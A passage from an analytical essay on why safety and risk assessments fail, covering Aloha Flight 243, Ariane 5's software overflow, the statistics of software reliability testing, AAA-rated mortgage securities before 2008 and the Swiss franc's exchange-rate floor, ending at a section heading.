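That November a Boeing team invited by Aloha reported that the structure of the airline's most heavily used 737s had deteriorated and that the airline needed a structural engineer immediately. Boeing discussed the findings only with Aloha, and the FAA's local inspector could not see them. In December an FAA team visited the airline and looked mainly at manuals and records. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin and popped rivets along the joints of almost every 737 in the fleet. The NTSB thought pilots and mechanics had come to accept these signs as normal,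 another example of normalization of deviance.

Finally, a passenger boarding Flight 243 saw a crack along the S-10L joint near the door. She told nobody until after the accident.

| Sign | Observable | Recorded | Passed on | Readable as danger | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's 1974 bulletin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as cracking | Yes |
| Boeing's 1987 alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as cracking | Yes, by eight months |
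| Boeing's 1987 review of Aloha | Yes | Yes | To Aloha, not the FAA | Yes | Yes, by five months |
| The crack by the door | Yes | No | No | Probably, to a mechanic | Yes, before take-off |

The 1974 bulletin, the alert and the review pass all five tests for a usable warning. A warning is usable if it justifies the right remedy, and Boeing had asked airlines to inspect the joint that failed, though none of the three warnings predicted that the roof would come off. The inspections were tedious and would have kept planes out of service, which was hard for an airline with few or no spares, but surely easier to bear than losing an aircraft.

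Downer replies that the warnings were visible only in hindsight. The cracks meant little to people who believed that no crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches between inspections. He adds that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that maintenance anywhere looks messy on close examination. Aloha also maintained that it had complied with every FAA requirement. Downer's argument is partly convincing. Maclin reports that Boeing kept pressurising the rear fuselage of a retired 737 until its cracks joined into one about 40 inches long, and the skin flapped open as designed. The test seemed to confirm the belief even for a worn fuselage, though most of the joints in this one were still glued. The NTSB concluded only that a wider order might have made the accident less likely. Since inspectors had missed detectable cracks in the joint they did examine, they could have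 missed those at S-10L too.

But Boeing's review found the planes in poor condition five months before the accident, so that warning was not a product of hindsight. Downer is right that the belief in flapping was reasonable and false, and it probably made everyone less worried about missing a crack. The accident may still have been avoidable, because mechanics can repair a corroded joint without knowing how it would eventually fail. Downer anticipates disagreement by calling the case "illustrative more than evidential" and says his argument stands on its own logic. That logic establishes that epistemic accidents are possible, but not how common they are.

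### Why airliners are so reliable

Airliners rarely crash, which is surprising if tests are so fallible. The FAA expects each safety-critical system to run for over a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. Testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years, so engineers test components and combine the results. If two independent units each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But units that look independent can fail together, as when a flock of birds flies into both engines. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that such calculations cannot justify claims of one failure in a billion hours, yet the record of most modern airliners matches the predictions.

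He argues that regulators really rely on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs very slowly. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Thousands of similar planes fly, often for 20 hours a day, which exposes rare faults. Investigators work hard to find the cause of each crash, and because designs change so little, the lesson still applies to the next model. After Flight 243, for example, the FAA required corrosion-control programmes and, eventually, replacement of the skin at the vulnerable joints.

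Downer's counterexample is Concorde, which needed new wings, alloys and cruising heights. Only 14 entered service. Concorde flew for 24 years before its one fatal crash, in 2000, but made only about 50,000 flights in total, against 232 million by 737s over the same period. Downer reckons it was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for a rate, with a 95% range from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million, but it showed that 24 years without a fatal crash had proved little about Concorde's safety.

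Two crashes of the 737 MAX, an updated version of a familiar aircraft, showed in 2018 and 2019 that a stable design does not remove every risk. Flight 243 also fits this account, because the glued joint was a new feature and Aloha's short hops through salt air were outside the conditions in which most 737s had built up their record.

### Why reactors are different

Downer thinks nuclear power cannot copy this method, because there are too few reactors and they vary too much. In 2011 the world had about 400. If all of them had run since 1954 without an accident, they would have accumulated 22,800 reactor-years, and by the rule of three the accident rate could still be as high as 1 in 7,600 reactor-years. Reactors also come in several basic types and generations, and builders adapt each one to its site. Regulators must therefore truly depend on tests and models. The rate of serious accidents,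 which he cites as between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 3,600 reactor-years, has been much higher than official assessments predicted.

After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from others. Downer points out that if one design's accidents are no evidence about another's safety, then neither are its years without an accident.

He probably underrates how much experience at one reactor can teach operators of others. Bert Dunn's proposed instructions, for example, would have applied to both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. His argument is stronger against claims of extreme reliability, because testing them would take far more reactor-years than anyone has. He suggests that governments should study the consequences of a meltdown as well as its likelihood, plan evacuations for more than small leaks, and reconsider putting several reactors on one site.

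## The first flight of Ariane 5

Software doesn't corrode or wear out as Aloha's 737 did, but it can still fail on a new machine after a good record on an old one. On 4 June 1996 Ariane 5, a new European rocket, made its first flight with guidance software almost identical to that of its predecessor, Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the main engine received its start command, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the loss to a number too large for the space the software allowed for it.

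### A number that did not fit

Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance units. Each had gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that worked out which way the rocket was pointing and how fast it was moving. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The rocket's main computer used the active unit's data to swivel the engine nozzles.

Before launch, each unit has to align itself by finding which way is down and which way is north. The alignment program assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off, yet it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Earlier Ariane rockets had this feature so that engineers could quickly resume a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds, instead of spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature,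 but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The program calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It stored this value in a 64-bit format that can hold very large numbers, then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded that limit and the conversion caused an error.

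The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This makes sense for random failures, because the backup is probably still working. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds before the active unit. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

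### Why Ariane 4's record was clean

The faulty conversion was a latent condition on Ariane 4 too. According to the board, Ariane 4's path during the first 40 seconds kept the horizontal bias below the limit with an adequate margin, so no flight could have produced a near miss. The shuttle's O-rings came back eroded and its tiles dented, but a conversion to a 16-bit integer gives no such warning, because it works perfectly up to the limit and fails completely beyond it. More clean Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about speeds that Ariane 4 never reached at that stage.

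Engineers had analysed the software and found seven variables that could cause this kind of conversion error. They wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three within range. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. The source code did not mention the reasoning, which made it hard for outside reviewers to question.

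Downer's idea of an epistemic accident does not fit this case well. Boeing had tested its belief that the 737's skin would flap open safely, but the Ariane partners had not checked their belief about horizontal bias against Ariane 5's trajectory, which they had agreed to leave out of the guidance unit's specification.

### The test that nobody ran

A simulated flight would have exposed the fault, and the project had two good opportunities to run one. The first was at the supplier, which rigorously tested the unit under physical conditions such as those of flight, including conditions beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. The supplier could also have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 launch while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation, but it did not because the specification did not include the trajectory.

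The second opportunity was a facility where engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, using real equipment for much of the control system. They had originally planned to include the guidance units. In 1992 they decided to use a software model of the units instead, for four reasons:

- The supplier's tests should already have fully qualified the units.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for checking the navigation software.
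- Engineers could simulate the units' failures only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made it harder to connect them.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project should have given up some accuracy to test the whole system together. The first argument was the weakest, because the supplier's tests had not covered the new trajectory. The precision of the signals would hardly have mattered for this fault, since the value that triggered it was far higher than anyone expected. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

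If a simulated flight before launch had shown both guidance units shutting down after half a minute, that result would have passed all five tests for a usable warning. The danger would have been clear without hindsight, and engineers could have removed it by switching off a function that Ariane 5 did not need. The board acknowledged, however, that design reviews had caught thousands of other problems and that this kind of error was not easy to spot on paper.

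### How long a test would have to run

One simulated flight would have revealed the fault because it was certain to appear on Ariane 5's trajectory. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, describe the control system as having a 100% probability of destroying the rocket. Faults that appear only under rare combinations of inputs are much harder to find by testing.

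If a program fails at a constant average rate, the rule of three works with hours in place of trials. To show with 95% confidence that the program meets aviation's standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

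NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure. If the chance of failure on a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the wait with one copy running is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and developers of such expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten. The wait is much shorter for a program that handles only one input a day. If testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they need only about 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

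Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took a Bayesian approach. They began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, to represent ignorance. After *t*₀ clean hours, the chance of at least *t* more is then:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If the only evidence is a test of 1,000 hours without failure, a program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. To conclude after such a short test that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, a tester must already have strong grounds for confidence. In one example, the tester put the chance at 46% beforehand, and the test raised it only to 50%.

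### Fixing faults and adding backups

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether developers could save time by fixing each fault they find and projecting the improvement into the future. One program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix removed about three-quarters of the remaining failures. At that pace the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would have to wait about 340,000 years to see it.

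Progress slows because common faults tend to appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers need another long clean run to rule that out.

Ariane 5's backup could not help because it was a copy of the primary system. Engineers can instead have separate teams write different versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs each, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because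 some inputs are hard for every team.

Testers also cannot easily show that the versions are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, a three-version system should fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, the system fails more than 300 times as often, yet a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

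### Alternatives to testing alone

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Regulators could require only the reliability that tests can demonstrate, or they could stop trying to measure reliability by experiment and rely on extrapolation or on reasoning about the design. Such reasoning could include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the larger system so that it does not need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. They also recommended simple designs, small changes to proven ones, and putting safety functions in separate subsystems that engineers can analyse thoroughly. They thought combining several kinds of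 evidence would help too, but only modestly.

Formal verification might not have saved Ariane 5 by itself, because the guidance unit followed its specification when it shut down. But to prove that the conversion could never overflow, engineers would have had to state a maximum for horizontal bias, and checking that figure would have led them to the new trajectory. Several of the board's recommendations also aim to have such assumptions stated and checked. The board wanted the project to list every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, include trajectory data in specifications, and simulate complete flights with as much real equipment as possible.

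In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but testers then had to trust the simulator and whatever judged the program's answers. Ariane 5 had already shown the risk of relying on a simulator, since engineers had simulated many complete flights with a model in place of the unit that failed. Littlewood and Strigini also regretted that nobody was collecting evidence of how often supposedly proven properties turned out to be false.

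### Conservative Bayesian claims

Much of the confidence in a critical system must therefore come from what people know before it runs, and that knowledge is hard to express as a full probability distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) began a line of work now called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

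For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, and it has a clean record. The other 10% covers systems with a fault. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have produced the same clean record. The chance that the system will now run five times as long again without a mishap is:

(0.9 + 0.1*x*⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

In the worst case, *x* ≈ 0.7, the chance is 94%, however long the record is. Such a fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but likely to appear soon.

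Bishop and colleagues apply this to the gradual release of self-driving vehicles. If a small fleet runs for a period without a mishap, that justifies running a larger fleet for a limited period, which provides more evidence. The table gives the prior confidence needed to be 95% sure of no mishap.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | How long that lasts if the fleet grows steadily from zero, as a multiple of past time | Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault |
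|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 93% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% |

A larger fleet uses up the allowance faster, so the allowance lasts for less time than the amount of operation suggests. To predict a hundred times further ahead than the record covers, an assessor needs almost all of the confidence beforehand. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar case for airliners, whose regulators initially need confidence only in a small fleet for its first six months or so.

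Extreme claims remain hard to support with this method. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a regulator who is 99% sure that the chance of an accident per flight is at most one in a billion. If that claim is wrong, the chance might be as high as one in 1,000. The upper bound on the risk of the next flight is then 0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming an even lower accident rate with the same 99% confidence would barely change the result.

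Successful tests can also mislead if they are too similar. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming that tests are independent can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they add that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, a long series of successful tests will eventually reduce it. This happens because a poor system would also be expected to pass many tests in a row if they were easy and much the same.

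The extension most relevant to Ariane 5 covers a change in operating conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because it has fewer hazardous situations. With 200 clean summer trials, the assessor is 84% confident that the car meets its safety target. Adding 1,000 clean winter trials raises this to 90%, which would take only about 120 additional summer trials, and the benefit levels off as more winter trials accumulate.

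The Ariane project in effect relied fully on Ariane 4's record without first checking that conditions on Ariane 5 were no worse. For the guidance software, that check would have required engineers to compare the two rockets' trajectories. They would have seen that Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, which would have given them a reason to recheck the unprotected conversion.

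## Top-rated mortgage securities before 2008

Ariane 4's clean record came from a gentler trajectory than Ariane 5 flew. Before 2008, banks and ratings agencies made a similar mistake about mortgages, judging their risk mostly from years in which American house prices rose. They turned large numbers of risky home loans into securities with the highest rating, AAA. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, notes that investors often took AAA to mean practically no risk of default. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund put the losses from the financial crisis at $1.4 trillion. The largest category, $290 billion, came from securities that banks had built out of other securities, most of them backed by mortgages.

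### How a risky pool produced a safe slice

A bank can sell its mortgages to a separate company, which pays for them by issuing securities that give investors a share of the borrowers' payments. The company can divide the securities into ranked slices, known as tranches, so that some investors bear less than the average risk of the pool and others bear more. When borrowers default, or stop paying, the bottom slice absorbs the first losses. Each higher slice loses nothing until the slices below it are worthless.

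Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two $1 loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A company holding the loans issues two $1 claims on them. The junior claim fails if either loan defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and the junior claim 19%. If the loans always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than a single loan. The safety of the senior claim therefore depends on how often the loans default together. Ratings agencies had little practice in estimating this, because they had always rated one company's bonds at a time.

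The top rating was valuable because many funds could buy only securities above a certain grade, and banks needed only half as much capital to hold AAA securities as to hold other investment-grade ones. About 60% of these sliced securities were AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Meanwhile, subprime lending, to borrowers with weak credit records, grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. By then it made up 23.5% of new American mortgages, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis.

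### An example with 100 loans

Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, five default in an average year, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The lower slices take the losses from the first 15 defaults. The top slice, which covers the other 85% of the pool, loses money only if more than 15 loans default.

If defaults are independent, the chance of exactly *k* of them is C(100, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* loans from 100. Summing this for *k* from 16 to 100 gives about 0.000037, so the top slice would lose money about once in 27,000 years.

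Now suppose that all the borrowers depend on the same housing market. In nine years out of ten, 2% of the loans default, but in the tenth, house prices fall and 32% default. The average is still 5% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%). But more than 15 defaults are almost certain in a bad year, so the chance of that happening in any given year rises to about one in ten.

| | Independent defaults | One bad year in ten |
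|---|---|---|
| Average default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of more than 15 defaults in a year | 0.004% | 10% |
| Typical loss to the top slice in a bad year | – | 17 of its 85 loans |

A ten-year record has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no bad year. An analyst with such a record would see a default rate of 2%, not 5%. If the analyst also assumed that defaults were independent, they would calculate the chance of more than 15 defaults as about 2 in 10 billion.

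Data on more loans would not help much in estimating how often bad years occur. Records of a million mortgages over the same ten years would give a very precise default rate for calm years but only ten observations of the housing market. The loans all depended on that market, much as Fukushima's six reactors shared one coastline. Ten calm years are consistent, at 95% confidence, with bad years occurring as often as one year in four.

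A calm decade is a reason to feel only somewhat safer. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that one year in ten is bad and that bad years never happen. After ten calm years, they should still give the first theory a 26% chance (0.35 ÷ 1.35). The chance that next year will be bad is then 2.6%, about 700 times the figure for independent defaults.

### Slices made from slices

Real top slices were often sturdier than the one in this example. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and paid back half its value if it did. The correlation between defaults in the same pool was 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that all the bonds default together. The bottom slice took the first 6% of losses, the middle slice the next 6%, and the top slice the rest. When the researchers doubled the chance of default to 10%,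 the top slice lost its AAA rating, but its expected payoff fell by only 0.01%.

The weakest securities came from a second round of slicing. Banks pooled slices from many different pools and divided the result again, producing a type of collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. In the simulation, the original middle slices earned the lowest investment grade, BBB−. But when Coval and colleagues pooled the 40 middle slices and cut them up again, even the new middle slice earned AAA. Small changes in the assumptions then did great damage to it:

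| Assumption changed | New rating of the AAA middle slice |
|---|---|
| Chance of default 7.5% instead of 5% | BBB range |
| Chance of default 10% instead of 5% | Below the rating scale, with half the expected payoff gone |
| Correlation 0.4 instead of 0.2 | Single B, well into junk |

Each original middle slice covers a narrow band of losses, so a moderate rise in defaults can wipe out many of them at about the same time. The simulation made these securities look safer than they were because it assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. Banks expected good loans in one region to make up for losses in another, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes borrowers defaulting in large numbers across the country. The share of CDOs by value that were built from other sliced securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

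MacKenzie, a sociologist, interviewed people in the market and found that part of the problem was how the agencies divided the work. One group rated mortgage securities. Its methods had developed from an earlier concern that borrowers would repay too early, and they included no explicit measure of correlation. A second group rated CDOs and treated correlation as a central concept. When CDOs made from mortgage securities appeared, the second group accepted the first group's ratings and largely applied its usual methods for company debt. Ariane's engineers had relied on their supplier's tests in much the same way.

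### Expected and actual results

Fitch, one of the three main ratings agencies, estimated from historical data that an AAA corporate bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years, and used such figures to rate collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). In 2007 alone, Moody's, another agency, downgraded 14% of the AAA slices of CDOs made from mortgage and other consumer-loan securities. Of the 30 such slices that the bank Merrill Lynch had underwritten that year, 27 fell from AAA to junk. Downgrades aren't defaults, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Fitch's, but even the best junk grade has a ten-year default rate of about 10%, more than 50 times the AAA rate. An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities, the kind these CDOs were usually made from, fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents in August 2008.

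One crucial assumption was that house prices would keep rising. On 22 March 2007, staff of First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, asked Fitch about its model for subprime securities. Fitch replied that the model assumed house prices would grow by a low or middling single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long. If they fell by 1% or 2% a year, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AAA slices. By the rule of three, 50 years without a fall are compatible with a chance of a fall as high as 6% each year. At that rate, a pool of new loans would have a 27% chance of facing a fall in house prices within five years.

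Honest error does not explain all the ratings. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* compares 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the results of an agency's own model. The AAA slices were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied, and CDOs with larger adjustments to the model's result did worse afterwards. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's standard for AA. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found an April 2007 email in which an analyst complained that a model missed half of a deal's risk and wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In December 2006, a manager at the same agency wrote of hoping to be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

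On the other hand, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS suffered some of the greatest losses because they had kept the slices they thought safest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concludes that they believed their own models. Their keeping the slices is good evidence that much of the confidence was sincere, since a bank that knew what the slices were worth would have sold them. It is weaker evidence about individuals, who earned bonuses while the business lasted. Downer's idea of an epistemic accident therefore fits these banks better than it fits the analysts who wrote those emails. Even the banks' belief about house prices was poorly founded, because it rested on a record that included no nationwide fall.

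### Stress tests based on a calm decade

Banks tested themselves against bad years using value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a fairly bad day, and stress tests, which estimate the effect of a chosen shock. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In his 2009 speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's director for financial stability, pointed out that under a normal distribution even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should occur about once in the age of the universe. His explanation was that the models were wrong.

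Haldane blamed the data. Banks had fitted their models in great detail to what he called the Golden Decade, from October 1998 to June 2007, when Britain's economy was unusually stable. Over the long run, the standard deviation was 4 times as large as in the Golden Decade for growth in national output, 5 times for unemployment and 7 times for inflation. The British regulator asked banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. The worst annual fall in output in the 25 years to 2007 was 1.4%, but in the full historical record a once-in-25-years shock averaged a fall of 3.8%.

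The error was largest for extreme events. Haldane calculated that a firm using Golden Decade data to price insurance against falls in British share prices in mid-2007 would have charged about 45% too little for ordinary cover and nearly 90% too little for cover that paid out only if prices halved. Correlations also changed in a crisis, when assets that had moved separately began to fall together, so banks were less diversified than they had calculated.

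Haldane thought people suffered from "disaster myopia", giving an event a lower probability the longer ago it happened and treating the probability as zero once it fell below some threshold. Officials were susceptible too. In *Seven Lessons From The Last Three Years*, a speech at the end of his term as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, John Gieve (2009) recalled that nearly 15 years of growth and low inflation had reinforced a consensus that economists had found the right way to manage the economy. A central bank can also create calm artificially by holding a price still, as Switzerland's did with the franc from 2011 to 2015.

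Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modeled a similar idea in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012). In the model, investors want safe income, and banks supply new securities that look as safe as traditional ones. Investors, and perhaps banks too, leave an unlikely bad outcome out of their calculations, so banks issue too many of the new securities. When news brings that outcome to mind, investors discover that they hold a risk they never meant to take, and they all try to move back into traditional safe assets. Prices can collapse even if nobody has borrowed to invest.

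The theory explains why a modest rise in subprime defaults caused such a panic. Investors in this theory give a bad year no chance at all, whereas the sensible learner in the earlier example still gave it a 2.6% chance after seeing ten calm years. Fitch's model fits the theory well, since it could not handle a fall in house prices.

But Haldane also told a story that fits this explanation badly. Some years before the crisis, British officials asked banks why the shocks in their stress tests were so mild. One person present replied that nobody had any incentive to show managers a severe test. In a shock that bad, staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. This banker had not overlooked the risk. Longer records would help people who have forgotten bad years, but they would do little to change the mind of someone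 who gains by ignoring those years.

### Can anyone predict a financial crisis?

The officials who managed the American crisis described financial crises as unpredictable. Timothy Geithner, a former treasury secretary, wrote that they "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) disputes this with data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. It places a country in the "red zone" when, over the past three years, debt has grown faster relative to national output than in 80% of the sample and asset prices have grown faster than in two-thirds of it. It applies the test separately to household debt with house prices and to business debt with share prices.

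A country in either red zone had roughly a 40% chance of a financial crisis starting within three years, compared with about 7% in normal times. The counts for each version of the signal are below. The "yellow zone" uses looser thresholds.

| Signal | Country-years with the signal | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises preceded by the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 20 of 50 |
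| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 (20%) | 41 of 50 |

Of the 170 red-zone years, 109 were false alarms, and 18 of the 50 crises came without a red-zone signal. The looser yellow-zone thresholds catch nine more crises but raise the number of false alarms to 412. Seven of the nine crises still missed came soon after an earlier crisis.

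The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. Under the three-year rule, the signals of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms. A regulator who had acted on them would have looked foolish for several years. Some of the other false alarms may also have been early warnings of real crises.

Greenwood and colleagues chose their method after 2008, so they tested whether their results depended on hindsight. When they used only data up to 2000, the business signal worked about as well as before and the household signal worked better. The results were somewhat weaker when they also set the thresholds from those data. The pattern therefore does not depend on the 2008 crisis, although economists in 2005 did not have this exact indicator.

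The chance of a crisis within a few years had risen to several times its normal level, though nobody could have named the month or the first bank to fail. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that chance at 31% for the United States in 2002 and 51% in 2006, once they include how many other countries were in the red zone. Shleifer co-wrote both this study and the theory of neglected risk, and the two are compatible because investors can ignore a risk that is visible in the data.

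Whether a regulator should act on a signal that is wrong nearly two-thirds of the time depends on the costs. Studies that allow for permanent damage put the average loss from a crisis at about one and a half years of national output, spread over the future. A 36% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of 54% of a year's output. If stricter lending rules reduced that expected loss by a tenth, they would be worth having at any cost below about 5% of a year's output, even after accounting for false alarms. But Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that there are no rigorous estimates of how much such policies help. They find that economies grew at nearly normal rates after false alarms, but this does not show what it would have cost to restrain a boom that was going to end harmlessly.

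### Who warned in time

In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, of the Bank for International Settlements, showed that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had predicted banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. The American figures soon matched the pattern. According to MacKenzie's *Safer than Safe*, Gillian Tett and her team at the Financial Times were the only mainstream journalists to cover the credit derivatives market in detail before the crisis. Tett saw large risks building up there. Robert Rodriguez, who ran First Pacific Advisors, described the call with Fitch in a June 2007 speech. By then it was too late for most investors, because banks had been issuing these securities at a peak rate of about $100 billion a quarter since late 2006.

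The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable and that people in finance and government had "ignored or discounted" the warning signs. It listed growth in risky lending, rising house prices, widespread reports of predatory loans and rising household debt. This list comes from a boom that ended in disaster, and the false alarms show that many booms do not. But the Commission also identified a remedy in the US Federal Reserve's unused power to set standards for mortgage lending.

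Together, Borio and Lowe's result and the American figures pass the five tests for a usable warning, provided that the danger is defined as a much higher risk of a crisis and not a certain one. People recorded and published the evidence years ahead, the Federal Reserve could act on it, and requiring lenders to check that borrowers could repay would have been bearable even if house prices had kept rising. The signal did not identify the AAA slices as the weak point, but it was a good reason to ask what would happen to them if house prices fell. Fitch could answer that question in a single phone call in March 2007.

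## The Swiss franc's exchange-rate floor

Fitch's mortgage model broke down if house prices stopped rising, but they had been rising for 50 years. Risk models for the Swiss franc relied on an even more misleading record, because the Swiss National Bank (SNB), the country's central bank, was deliberately holding the exchange rate steady. From September 2011 it stopped the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. It abandoned this floor without notice on 15 January 2015, and the franc jumped so far that several currency brokers failed or needed rescue.

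### How the floor worked

During the euro crisis of 2011, investors bought francs for safety. The franc rose so much that the Swiss National Bank (SNB) feared a recession and falling prices, and its interest rate was already about zero. On 6 September it promised to buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities" to keep the euro at 1.20 francs or more. According to Reuters' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc* (2011), the franc immediately lost about 8% of its value.

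Whenever the euro sank towards 1.20 francs, the SNB could create new francs and buy euros with them. A country that props up its own currency has to spend foreign reserves and can run out. The SNB was instead holding its currency down, and *Did Markets Anticipate the Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap?* (Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind, 2015) points out that a central bank can print as much of its own money as it likes. But each purchase left the SNB holding more euros, on which it would lose money if the euro later fell.

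By January 2015 the euro was falling against the dollar, and investors expected the European Central Bank to announce bond purchases that would weaken it further. On 12 January Jean-Pierre Danthine, the SNB's vice-chairman, said that the minimum rate "must remain the cornerstone of our monetary policy" (Funke, Loermann and Moessner, 2017, *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015*). According to ForexLive's *CHF cap at 1.2000 vs EUR must remain pillar of monetary policy*, he also said it was "very possible" that the bond purchases would make the floor harder to defend. About 60 hours later, the SNB abolished the floor.

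### The jump and the losses

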